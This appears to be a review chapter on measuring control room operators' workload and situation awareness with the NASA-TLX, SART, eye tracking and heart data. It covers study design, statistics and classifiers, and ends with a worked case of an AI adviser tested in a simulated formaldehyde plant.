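| Factor | Why it matters | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and posture | Activity raises heart rate, and standing changes the activity of both branches. | Keep the operator seated, and record movement. |
| Speech | Talking disrupts breathing and so changes variability. | Compare periods with similar amounts of talking, or record a baseline with calm speech. |
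| Breathing | Slower or deeper breathing increases variability. | Record breathing with a chest sensor. |
| Caffeine and alcohol | Both can change heart activity for hours. | Set the same rules before every session. |
| Temperature | Heat can raise heart rate, and heat and cold change the blood vessels that optical sensors rely on. | Keep the room temperature constant. |
| Fitness | Long-term training slows the resting heart. | Compare people with themselves. |
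| Excitement or fear | Emotion can raise heart rate without any extra mental work. | Give practice sessions, and ask people how they felt. |

Sinichi and colleagues told participants to avoid caffeine for two hours before the session, alcohol for 24 hours and intense exercise the day before. Other studies can easily copy these rules, though going without coffee may affect someone who drinks it every morning.

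Speech is a particular problem in a control room. An operator without the adviser may telephone a colleague about the fault, while one with the adviser reads the diagnosis silently. Their heart rate variability could differ because only one of them was talking. Quigley and colleagues note that even talking silently to oneself during a hard task can disturb breathing.

Emotion is harder to control because the adviser may be meant to reduce it. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* calls separating such influences from mental load the main challenge with heart rate. If an adviser makes operators less afraid, their heart rates may fall even though they have just as much to think about. Reducing fear would still be a benefit, but a different one from reducing mental work.

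### Fighter pilots

Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris (2018), in *Comparison of NASA-TLX scale, Modified Cooper-Harper scale and mean inter-beat interval*, tested 27 Finnish F/A-18 pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew eight landing approaches with the same number of warnings, radio calls and other extra tasks, but the time available ranged from about six and a half minutes to three and a half. The researchers then picked each pilot's best, average and worst approach.

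| | Rest | Best approach | Average approach | Worst approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean interval between beats | 852 ms | 730 ms | 683 ms | 678 ms |
| NASA-TLX (sum of six ratings) | – | 14.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

Both measures distinguished the best approach from the other two. Only the NASA-TLX distinguished the average approach from the worst, since the intervals for those two differed by 4.5 ms, which was far from significant.

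Mansikka and colleagues suggest that some pilots may have stopped trying harder once an approach became too difficult. The pilots' Effort ratings fit this explanation, because they did not rise significantly between the average and worst approaches. But the pilots may also have rated their workload higher because they knew they had flown badly. The Performance item accounted for more than a quarter of the rise in NASA-TLX scores. The NASA-TLX was therefore not necessarily the better measure of workload here.

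Pilots' heartbeat intervals did not correlate with their NASA-TLX scores, but the two could still be related within each pilot. Average intervals differed widely between pilots even at rest, with a standard deviation of 176 ms, and the paper describes no correction for this in the correlations. A pilot with a naturally slow heart rate would have long intervals however hard they worked.

The results also show why fixed heart rate limits are unsuitable for mental work. Diarra and colleagues describe a scheme, taken from a study of machine industry workers, that counts 70 to 100 beats a minute as low workload. The pilots averaged about 88 beats a minute on their worst approaches, so the scheme would have classed those approaches as low workload. The scheme also covered physical work, which can raise heart rate much further than mental work does.

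### Image analysts

*Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures* (Tripp, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 20 students and graduates of an intelligence training centre counted people or vehicles in one-minute videos that experts had rated as easy or hard. Participants counted less accurately in the hard videos and rated their workload higher on the NASA-TLX. The durations of their fixations and saccades also changed, but heart rate and heart rate variability did not differ significantly between easy and hard videos.

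The heart may still respond to this kind of work. Tripp and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the heart data was a substantial problem, and they don't report the averages, so readers can't tell whether there was a small difference. Counting cars on a screen may also take concentration without causing much arousal.

The eye results are uncertain because the researchers tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, and only the saccade result was well below the usual threshold (p = .002). Pupils also narrowed in the hard videos, the opposite of the usual finding, and the eye tracker's signal tended to be worse in those videos. The study provides stronger evidence for the NASA-TLX than for choosing gaze over heart rate.

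### Control centre operators

The study closest to the control room example is by Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*. They recorded 40 men at work in cement, city traffic and power plant control centres, in five-minute blocks of rest, low workload, high workload and recovery.

| | Rest | Low workload | High workload | Recovery |
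|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| RMSSD (ms) | 77.5 | 83.2 | 76.8 | 108.7 |
| Low/high-frequency ratio | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The weighted NASA-TLX score rose from 52.1 under low workload to 63.4 under high workload. Heart rate and the frequency ratio changed significantly across the four blocks, while RMSSD and SDNN did not.

This is weak evidence that heart rate measures workload in a real control room. Heart rate rose by only about two beats a minute from low to high workload, and it was highest during recovery, when the operators were sitting in a quiet room. The recovery block came at the end of the shift, so fatigue or the time of day may have affected heart rate as much as workload did.

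The statistics also contain errors. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants, correspond to 57 people in four groups instead of 40 in three. The reported effect size for heart rate is .608, but the effect size calculated from the other published figures is about .08. The study is therefore weak evidence for using heart rate to measure workload, although it shows that recording an ECG at operators' desks is practical.

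### The wider evidence

A systematic review of 29 studies of pilots by Wang, Houghton and Majumdar (2024), *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, found that heart rate usually rose with workload. Results for heart rate variability were inconsistent, and studies that measured both generally found heart rate more sensitive. Samples ranged from 7 to 35 people, and about a third of the studies had ten or fewer.

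In contrast, *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* calls heart rate variability more accurate and sensitive than heart rate, but says it works best for short, simple tasks and large contrasts, such as mental activity against inactivity. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* likewise reports that variability distinguishes a task from rest better than it distinguishes levels of difficulty. An adviser usually makes a task easier or harder without turning it into rest, so heart rate seems the better main measure for a study involving an adviser.

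Heart rate and workload ratings can also peak at different times. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which pilots' heart rates were highest during takeoff and landing, but the pilots rated their workload highest during a stretch of instrument flying. Takeoff and landing may have been more exciting or frightening without requiring more thought.

*Estimate the Cognitive Load Using Electrocardiographic Measure* (2025) is a filmed protocol for recording and analysing heart data while people work with an AI on tasks of varying difficulty. Its findings suggest that people adapt how they make decisions to the difficulty of the task, and that their cognitive load varies as a result. Comparing difficulty levels helps check whether the measure responds to the task. To find out whether the AI reduces cognitive load, researchers also need to compare the same tasks with and without it.

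In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) designed a crossover study that compares programmers with themselves. They recorded heart rate variability alongside the six NASA-TLX ratings.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* proposes heart rate variability as a measure of load for power grid operators, claiming that it consistently falls as mental workload rises. Wang and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it less consistent.

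### What heart data can't show about awareness

Heart data provide evidence about arousal and effort. They do not directly measure situation awareness, because no pattern of heartbeats indicates that a participant knows the cooling flow has dropped or why.

An operator whose heart rate stays at 72 beats per minute during the pump failure may have the fault under control, or may not have noticed it. A rise to 90 could mean that the operator has just understood the danger, or that they are confused and frightened. The adviser makes heart rate harder to interpret, because a confident but wrong diagnosis could calm an operator as much as a correct one.

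To tell these cases apart, the researcher still needs factual questions like those in SAGAT or SPAM.

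## Designing the study and analysing the measures together

A control room study can fit the questionnaires, the factual questions and the sensors into one session of about three hours. In the plan below, each operator handles three faults: one without the adviser, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice.

### One session, minute by minute

| Start | Step | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Consent, instructions and electrodes | 10 |
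| 0:10 | Training with the screens, the adviser, the freezes and both questionnaires | 40 |
| 0:50 | Eye tracker calibration | 5 |
| 0:55 | Resting baseline in front of the quiet plant | 5 |
| 1:00 | First scenario, with two freezes for factual questions | 19 |
| 1:19 | Raw TLX | 1 |
| 1:20 | SART | 2 |
| 1:22 | Break | 8 |
| 1:30 | Second round, from calibration to break | 40 |
| 2:10 | Third round, without the break | 32 |
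| 2:42 | Interview and debriefing | 18 |

The training is long because operators who are still learning the screens will find the first scenario harder, whatever the condition. In *Multi-modal Data Collection and Preliminary Statistical Analysis for Cognitive Load Assessment*, Krstevska, Gjoreski and colleagues gave 25 people six kinds of task, always starting with the same memory test. Scores varied a lot only on that test, perhaps because people were still settling in. Training should continue until an operator stops improving, even if this takes more than 40 minutes.

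A new baseline before every scenario allows for slow changes in the pupils and heart over three hours, for example as the operator tires.

Each 19-minute scenario has 15 minutes of plant time and up to four minutes of freezes. The researcher excludes the freezes from the eye and heart data and tells operators to ignore them when rating their workload. The factual questions may lower operators' SART ratings by making them realise how much they missed. This happens in every condition, so comparisons between conditions are still fair, but readers shouldn't compare the SART scores with those from studies without freezes.

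### Choosing the conditions

Comparing operators with themselves requires far fewer people than comparing separate groups, but one scenario can then affect the next. An operator who has just noticed a wrong diagnosis may check all later advice more carefully.

Counterbalancing spreads order effects across the conditions by giving operators different orders. Three conditions have six possible orders, and so do three faults, so 36 operators would cover every combination once. With 40 operators the balance is slightly uneven, which matters little if the analysis accounts for order and fault. The researcher should also check whether correct advice helped less when it came after wrong advice. If it did, a separate group for each condition may be the better design, even though it requires more operators.

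The scenario with wrong advice is the best test of whether operators understand the plant or just follow the adviser. The advice has to be plausible, and the plant's readings have to contradict it. For example, the adviser could blame a blocked filter while the pump current shows that the pump has stopped. Operators will soon learn to ignore the adviser if half of its advice is wrong, so it can also give correct advice on several minor matters in each scenario. Operators should learn in training that the adviser is sometimes wrong.

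The displays with and without the adviser should differ only in the advice. If the new screen also groups the alarms and plots trends, a drop in workload may come from those features. A fair control display would have the same grouping, trends, layout and brightness, with a plain list of alarms where the diagnosis would be. A plant deciding whether to buy the whole system could reasonably compare the old screens with the new ones, but the result wouldn't show whether the AI caused any difference.

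Operators will know whether they have the adviser, even if the control display is perfect. Mariani, Lambranzi and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload*, had a similar problem with a robotic suit that assists walking, because the 18 participants could hear when it was on. In two of three tasks, participants rated workload higher on average when they wore the suit switched off than when they wore it switched on. The differences weren't significant, but Mariani and colleagues suspect that expectations of help affected the ratings. Neutral instructions reduce this risk, and expectations are less likely to affect factual questions and action logs than ratings.

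### Matching one rating to thousands of samples

In 15 minutes, an eye tracker running at 60 Hz records 54,000 samples and the operator's heart beats about 1,100 times, but the operator gives only one NASA-TLX score.

All the recordings need a common clock. The simulator can send each device a signal at the start and end of every scenario, which also shows whether a clock has drifted. If the eye tracker's clock is two seconds off, an operator who looked at the pump current just after deciding may seem to have checked it before deciding.

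The simplest way to match the sensors to the rating is to average them over the whole scenario, but this can hide what the adviser did. Suppose the fault occupies the last three of the 15 minutes, and the operator's pupils widen by these amounts from the baseline:

| | First 12 minutes | Last 3 minutes | Whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adviser | +0.05 mm | +0.35 mm | +0.11 mm |
| With adviser | +0.11 mm | +0.11 mm | +0.11 mm |

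The averages are the same, although with the adviser the operator's pupils responded much less to the fault and slightly more to the quiet period.

Matthews and colleagues point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that peaks and surprises can have a disproportionate effect on a workload rating, so the rating may not reflect the average workload. An operator may therefore rate mainly a three-minute fault, while the researcher compares that rating with sensor data mostly from the quiet period.

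Averaging measures over the whole scenario suits a study of long shifts, while a study of emergencies needs only the data from the minutes after the first alarm. *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control* analysed heart and pupil data both as one value per task and as a series over time.

Shorter periods with very short ratings also help. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024) had 50 people watch 15 gauges in ten nine-minute blocks. After each block, participants rated their fatigue, engagement and effort with one question each, and most gaps between blocks lasted only about half a minute.

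Copying a single NASA-TLX score onto every minute of a 15-minute recording creates 15 rows of data, but they don't show how workload changed from minute to minute.

### Choosing the main outcomes

With six TLX ratings, ten SART ratings, factual questions and several sensors, some result will probably favour the adviser by chance. The researcher should therefore name one main outcome for each thing the study is about before collecting any data:

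| What the study is about | Main outcome |
|---|---|
| Workload | Raw TLX |
| Situation awareness | Share of comprehension questions answered correctly |
| Performance | Whether the operator took the right action before the automatic shutdown |

The SART understanding ratings, gaze, pupil size and heart rate can then help to explain the main results.

The Bonferroni correction limits false positives by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For example, Mariani and colleagues made 18 comparisons, so they required p-values below 0.28%.

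The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. The researcher compares the smallest of three p-values with .05 ÷ 3, the next with .05 ÷ 2 and the largest with .05, and stops at the first that fails. With p-values of .012, .020 and .040, all three results pass under Holm, but only the first passes under Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with .05 ÷ 3.

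Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons if they would call the adviser a success when any one outcome improved, but not if every outcome has to pass. The claim that an adviser relieves operators without leaving them uninformed needs no correction, because it requires workload to fall and awareness not to.

The claim about awareness needs a different test, because a non-significant drop doesn't show that operators were just as well informed. The researcher has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as ten percentage points on the comprehension questions. The claim is supported only if the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) excludes a loss that large.

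### Why 40 people in three scenarios are not 120 cases

If 40 operators each rate three scenarios, the data file has 120 rows. But an operator who gives one high rating will probably give two more, so each operator's second and third rows add less information than ratings from new people would.

Suppose 20 operators handle three faults with the adviser and another 20 handle them without it. The groups' average raw TLX scores differ by 7 points, the standard deviation is 18, and ratings by the same operator correlate at .6.

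| | Rows treated as independent | One average per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per group | 60 | 20 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
| p-value | .04 | .16 |

The first analysis finds a significant effect only because it counts everyone three times.

When the same people work in both conditions, ignoring who gave which rating can cause the opposite error. Operators A and B from the first section rated workload at 70 and 40 without the adviser, and at 55 and 25 with it. Each operator's rating fell by 15 points, but an analysis that ignores the pairing treats the 30-point difference between A and B as noise, which could hide the effect.

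A mixed model avoids both errors by including a term for the participant. For the study with three conditions, it could be:

Score = average without the adviser + effect of correct or wrong advice + effect of order + effect of the fault + operator's own level + remaining variation

The operator's own level is how far that person tends to score above or below the others. For A and B, the model would estimate these levels as 15 points above and 15 points below the average, and the effect of the adviser as −15 points. The model can also use data from operators who missed a scenario, for example because the simulator crashed.

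For outcomes with two possible values, such as whether the operator looked at the pump current, the researcher needs a logistic version of the model, which predicts the probability of a yes. For the factual questions, the model should also include a term for the question, since some questions are harder than others.

Operators may also differ in how much the adviser helps them. A mixed model can estimate this variation, but only if operators work in the same condition more than once. With one scenario per condition, a large drop in an operator's rating could mean that the adviser suited them or that they found that fault easy.

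### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 20 people in each of two separate groups, a study has that chance only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the TLX scores is 18, that is about 16 points.

The table compares this design with others, assuming a correlation of .5 between each person's two scores when everyone works in both conditions.

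| Design | Total people | Difference detectable with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 20 | 40 | 16 points |
| Two groups of 52 | 104 | 10 points |
| 12 people in both conditions | 12 | 16 points |
| 28 people in both conditions | 28 | 10 points |
| 40 people in both conditions | 40 | 8 points |

A study with a dozen operators can therefore detect as small a difference as one with two groups of 20, if every operator works in both conditions. It could detect even smaller differences if each operator handled several faults per condition.

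Sixteen points is a large reduction to expect from an adviser. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*, report TLX scores from three simulator studies of nuclear control rooms, with standard deviations of about 15 to 17. In one study, 30 experienced operators averaged only 28. A comparison of two groups of 20 such operators would be likely to detect an effect only if the adviser lowered the average to about 13. People in Grier's collection who did nothing but wait scored about the same, so the adviser would have to remove nearly all the workload.

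Students are easier to recruit in large numbers. In another of the three studies, 71 students averaged 31, close to the experienced operators' 28, though the students used a touchscreen instead of a conventional panel. But both groups followed a set procedure, and students can't stand in for operators who have to diagnose a fault from experience.

### How weakly the measures agree

Workload measures often disagree, or "dissociate". For example, NASA-TLX scores might fall when participants use the adviser, while their heart rate stays the same and their pupils widen slightly.

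The best-known evidence comes from Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*. They had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while looking for threats, for changes on a map, or for both. The researchers recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heartbeats and eye movements. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each of 12 task conditions.

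Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, lists how the measures from this study correlated with overall NASA-TLX scores:

| Measure | Correlation with NASA-TLX |
|---|---|
| Time between heartbeats | −.02 |
| Heart rate variability | .11 |
| Fixation duration | −.02 |
| Index of mental activity based on the pupil | .03 |
| Self-rated distress | .61 |

None of the 11 bodily measures correlated with the NASA-TLX above .19. They also correlated only weakly with each other unless they came from the same sensor. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) seems to describe the same experiment. Its factor analysis produced several groups of measures, each from a single bodily system, and no general workload factor.

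Noise is not a good explanation for this result, because the individual measures were reliable and several changed with the demands of the task.

Workload ratings are only slightly better at predicting performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* lists correlations between NASA-TLX scores and ten performance measures, from samples of 101 to 342 people. Higher workload went with significantly worse performance on only four of the ten measures, and the strongest correlation was −.35. The Performance item alone correlated significantly with seven measures, and its strongest correlation was −.50. People often know how well they did, even when their overall workload score doesn't reflect it.

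Some studies report much closer agreement. In *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*, 30 people sat through lectures at three levels of crowding, and their NASA-TLX scores correlated at −.74 with RMSSD, the measure of beat-to-beat variability. But the analysis treated each person's three results as independent, giving 90 observations, so the p-values are too small. Crowding also affected both measures. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about −.33, even if the two measures were unrelated among people at the same level of crowding. Agreement still seems to have been unusually strong.

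*Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), a study of ten students reading charts, pooled its data in a similar way but reached the opposite conclusion. NASA-TLX scores correlated at .69 with response time and −.35 with accuracy. The paper calls both correlations weak, although .69 is fairly strong, and concludes that the measures may capture different aspects of workload. A correlation of −.35 among ten people would be far from significant, so the reported p-value below .005 must come from counting each student's tasks as separate cases.

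### Agreement between people and within them

A correlation between people can be near zero even when two measures agree perfectly about the task. Suppose three operators each handle an easy and a hard fault:

| | TLX, easy | TLX, hard | Heart rate, easy | Heart rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 30 | 45 | 65 | 70 |
| Operator B | 60 | 75 | 62 | 67 |
| Operator C | 45 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

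The hard fault raised each operator's TLX score by 15 points and heart rate by five beats per minute. Yet the correlation between the two measures across the three operators is slightly negative (−.16), because operator B gives high ratings and operator C has a high heart rate.

The weak correlations in the ground vehicle study therefore don't prove that heart rate and ratings change independently when a task gets harder. When the researchers analysed the changes between low and high workload instead, they found signs of an effort factor that linked heart rate variability with oxygen in the front of the brain. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* also suggests that the measures may agree more closely within people than between them.

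In a study of an adviser, the relevant agreement between measures is within each operator. The researcher can check it by subtracting each operator's average on a measure from their scores on that measure before correlating the measures, or by including a participant term in the model. Either method needs more than two or three scenarios per person to work well.

### Explanations for dissociation

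People may base their ratings on something other than effort. *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility* found that listeners rated their effort higher when they understood less, but their pupil responses only partly matched these ratings. The paper concludes that listeners probably judged their effort by how well they had done. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, found that the number of tasks people do at once affects their workload ratings more than it affects their performance. An AI adviser that gives operators another panel to monitor could therefore raise their ratings even if it improves their performance.

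Greater effort can also go with either better or worse performance. Yeh and Wickens found that conditions in which people try harder improve performance but also raise workload ratings. Pütz and colleagues reconcile this with the more familiar finding that high workload goes with poor performance. When a task gets harder, people usually try harder but still do worse, whereas trying harder at the same level of difficulty helps. Wider pupils can therefore accompany worse or better performance, depending on whether the task got harder or the person just tried harder.

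In a gauge-watching experiment, wider pupils and higher heart rate variability both predicted better performance, although researchers usually take higher variability as a sign of less effort. Only the pupil results were consistent with participants' ratings.

Fatigue complicates this further, because over a long task people tend to invest less effort while feeling that the task takes more. By the third scenario of a session, an operator's effort rating could therefore rise while their pupils narrow. Both measures could be accurate, with the rating reflecting the effort the operator feels and pupil size reflecting the effort they invest.

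People may also give up when a task gets too hard. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the game was harder, although scores kept falling as difficulty rose. A researcher who looked only at pupils might correctly conclude that players put less effort into the hardest version, but would be wrong to conclude that it was easier.

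A more radical explanation is that the measures disagree because workload is not a single thing. Matthews and colleagues cite four simulation studies in which harder tasks always raised ratings but produced a different pattern of bodily responses each time. Heart rate variability even rose with task demands in some cases. They don't rule out that better instruments would make the measures interchangeable, but they are sceptical because noticing one's own workload, reacting physically and allocating attention are different processes.

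### Why disagreement does not show which measure is wrong

If an adviser lowers TLX scores but not heart rate, the operators may be reporting the relief they expected to feel. Alternatively, their mental work may have fallen while their heart rate depended mainly on the danger of the fault, which was the same in both conditions. Heart rate may also have been too insensitive to show a drop in workload. The heart rate readings aren't necessarily more accurate than the TLX scores just because operators can't choose them.

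Including an easy and a hard fault, both without the adviser, adds a scenario to the session but makes a null result much easier to interpret. If heart rate is higher with the hard fault than the easy one but doesn't fall with the adviser, that is some evidence that the adviser didn't reduce workload. If heart rate doesn't respond to the hard fault either, the researcher can't conclude anything about the adviser from it.

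The researcher also has to show that the measures differ. A significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for the other do not show this, because p-values of .04 and .06 reflect nearly the same evidence. *Voice Familiarization Training Improves Speech Intelligibility and Reduces Listening Effort* put effort ratings and pupil size on the same scale by converting both to standard deviations from the mean, then tested whether the effect of competing sound depended on the measure. Ratings responded more than pupils (p < .001). The ratings were therefore more sensitive, but possibly because the pupil measure was noisier.

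Small studies can't settle whether two measures agree. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write prompts, and compared NASA-TLX scores with a measure of brain activity in four people. All four rated their workload lower with the system, and the brain measure fell in three of them. People with larger drops on one measure tended to have smaller drops on the other (r = −.82), but with only four people the correlation was not significant (p = .18). The paper calls this a dissociation, but chance would explain it equally well.

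### Reporting side by side or in one index

The safest way to combine the measures is to report each one separately and then interpret the pattern. For example, readers who see that ratings fell, heart rate stayed the same and operators missed more comprehension questions can judge the explanation for themselves. In the ground vehicle study, bodily measures and self-rated stress each independently helped predict performance, so leaving out either would have lost information. But researchers can usually find an explanation for any pattern, so they should write down beforehand what each pattern would mean.

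A composite index puts the measures on a common scale and averages them. Suppose TLX scores fall by 0.6 standard deviations with the adviser, pupil size stays the same and heart rate rises by 0.3. The average change is −0.1, which suggests almost no change. Averaging works best when the measures reflect the same thing and differ mainly through noise, but the evidence on dissociation gives little reason to assume that they do.

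An index also requires every measure from every person. In the assistive device study, only nine of 11 participants had usable heart data, so an index that included heart rate would have excluded the other two.

An index can still be useful for prediction. If one based on heart rate and gaze reliably predicted which operators were about to miss an alarm, a plant's managers could use it without deciding whether it measured workload. Researchers would have to choose the weights using one group of operators and test the index on another.

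### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to sort new recordings into categories, such as low, medium and high workload. It can give more weight to the measures that best distinguish the categories, and can update its estimate every minute without the operator having to answer any questions.

Guan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Assessment of Pilot Cognitive Workload Using ECG and Eye-Tracking Features*, trained a model on heart and gaze data from 30 trainee pilots. Each trainee made nine ten-minute flights in a fighter simulator, three each on an easy, a medium and a hard task. The trainees rated their overall workload after each flight, but filled in the NASA-TLX only after all nine. Both kinds of rating rose with task difficulty.

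The researchers calculated the heart and eye measures over one-minute windows, with a new heart window starting every 30 seconds. They kept six heart measures and five eye measures, trained a separate model on each set, and combined the two models' outputs. The labels appear to have been the three designed levels of difficulty.

| Data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Logistic regression | 41% |
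| Heart | Random forest | 89% |
| Gaze and pupil | K-nearest neighbours | 66% |
| Gaze and pupil | Random forest | 71% |
| Both | Combined model | 96% |

The model's 96% accuracy is well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers split the data for training and testing. Each ten-minute flight yields 19 overlapping windows of heart data, or about 5,100 across all the pilots, and neighbouring windows share half their data. If the researchers split the windows at random, nearly every test window had a close match from the same flight in the training data. The model could then score well by matching heartbeat patterns from the same pilot and flight.

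The large performance gap between the simple and flexible models is consistent with this explanation. Logistic regression, which fits a general trend across pilots, did little better than chance on the heart data. The random forest can learn combinations of values specific to each pilot. Its better performance may also reflect a real but complicated pattern, and only a test on new pilots could distinguish between the two explanations.

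The flights differed in more than workload. The easy task was a cruise past four waypoints, while the other two were circuits around an airfield. The hard task took place in cloud and the others in clear daylight, so screen brightness could have affected pupil size. A classifier can use any of these differences to get the label right.

A better test keeps all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set. The classroom crowding study did this, as did *REVELIO* (2025), a study of people doing memory tasks and playing video games. *REVELIO* also tested its models on a middle level of difficulty that was not in the training data. For the control room, the test set should contain new operators and a new kind of fault.

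Readers should also look at the number of people rather than the number of samples. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) reports 3,960 samples, but they came from 11 people. The total counts five signals separately, although the researchers recorded them at the same time.

### The problem of labels

A classifier can only be as good as its labels, which Krstevska and colleagues say can come from people's ratings, the designed difficulty of the task, or performance.

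*Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) rescaled NASA-TLX scores from several EEG datasets to run from 0 to 100, then labelled roughly the lowest third in each dataset as low workload, the middle third as medium and the highest third as high. With this method, some recordings always count as high workload, even if nobody found the task hard. The same score might also count as high in one dataset and medium in another.

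The paper describes its target as the workload that people experience, which is a fair description. But it would be circular to call the classifier's output an objective measure that avoids the biases of self-report, because the classifier is trained to predict what people would have written on the form, even though the sensor data are objective in the sense that people don't choose them.

Suppose operators like the adviser and so rate their workload 15 points lower with it, although they work just as hard. Their recordings with the adviser then get lower workload labels. If anything in the recordings reveals that the adviser was on, such as looks at its panel, the classifier can learn to associate that with low workload. Its output will then show lower workload with the adviser, as the NASA-TLX does, but this agreement isn't independent confirmation because the classifier was trained on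 the same ratings.

Labels based on designed difficulty avoid this circularity. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* used such labels, with the NASA-TLX only as a check. But a veteran and a trainee who handle the same fault would get the same label, however much their workload differs. Labels based on performance have the same problem if both people handle the fault equally well.

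A classifier trained on workload ratings can still be useful for estimating, minute by minute, how loaded operators would say they were, provided it works on people who weren't in its training data. To show that it measures more than self-reported workload, researchers have to test it against something other than the ratings. For example, they could check whether its estimate just before a second fault predicts how quickly a new operator notices that fault, and whether it predicts this better than the operator's own NASA-TLX score.

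## A worked case: an AI adviser in a chemical plant control room

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant and collected data with the NASA-TLX, SART, spoken questions, eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. People with the adviser acted faster in two of the three faults. The papers from the experiment contradict themselves on whether the adviser also improved situation awareness, but the limited evidence suggests that it reduced awareness.

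### The plant and the three faults

The simulated plant makes about 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a control room with three screens. The middle screen shows the whole plant, the left shows a close-up of one section, and the right shows the alarms and other support. The plant has 80 alarms, including some nuisance alarms that the operator can safely ignore.

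Ninety-two people took part, in four groups. Two groups had procedures on paper, a third had them on screen, and the fourth had them on screen plus a panel with the AI's suggestions. The papers about the adviser compare the third and fourth groups, whose displays differed only in the panel. The third group is a good control because faster access to procedures can't explain a difference between the two.

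Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled three faults, always in the same order. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control in the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops and the tank could implode. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
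2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section. Adjusting the cooling water doesn't solve the problem, so the operator calls a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Until it is fixed, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms arrive.

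### How the adviser worked

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built the adviser around a dynamic influence diagram, a model of how causes, actions and consequences affect one another over time. It contains the physical equations of the process and puts a cost on outcomes such as a tank implosion. For each possible action, it calculates an expected utility:

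Expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (value of the outcome × its probability given the readings)

The adviser recommends the action with the highest expected utility, looking ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps.

The diagram works with ranges rather than exact numbers. For the first fault, it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), then suggested 5.6. If that number had fallen outside the range, the panel would have shown only the range.

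The panel also showed the probable cause, sometimes before the first alarm, and a shortened procedure. When the suggestion changed, a box blinked to alert the participant.

The adviser's first suggestion was not always right. In the second fault, it initially gave the control valve as the cause and identified the failed nitrogen supply only after checking again ten seconds later. In the third, its first recommendation did not solve the problem, and it then recommended calling the supervisor. But the experiment had no scenario in which the adviser kept giving a wrong diagnosis, so it did not test whether people would notice one.

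### How many people the results describe

The preprint *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants, 23 without the AI and 25 with it, but those groups add up to 48. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), has the same mistake. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the same group sizes and a total of 48.

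Different results come from different subsets of people. This is a bigger problem for readers than having one person more or less, which hardly changes an average. The response time analysis used 21 people in each group, and the smartwatch results came from 14 people without the AI and 17 with it. According to the data article by Amazu and colleagues, the first 20 participants in the whole experiment had no eye recordings. So if workload ratings and pupil size seem to agree, that could be partly because they describe different people.

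### Faster action, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and how long they took to set the right value. People with the AI were significantly faster in the first two faults, but not in the third.

This gain in speed is the clearest benefit in the experiment. It is unsurprising, because the panel told people which control to change and often what value to enter. Speed matters when a tank is losing pressure, but someone who copies 5.6 from the panel can respond quickly without knowing why the pressure is dropping.

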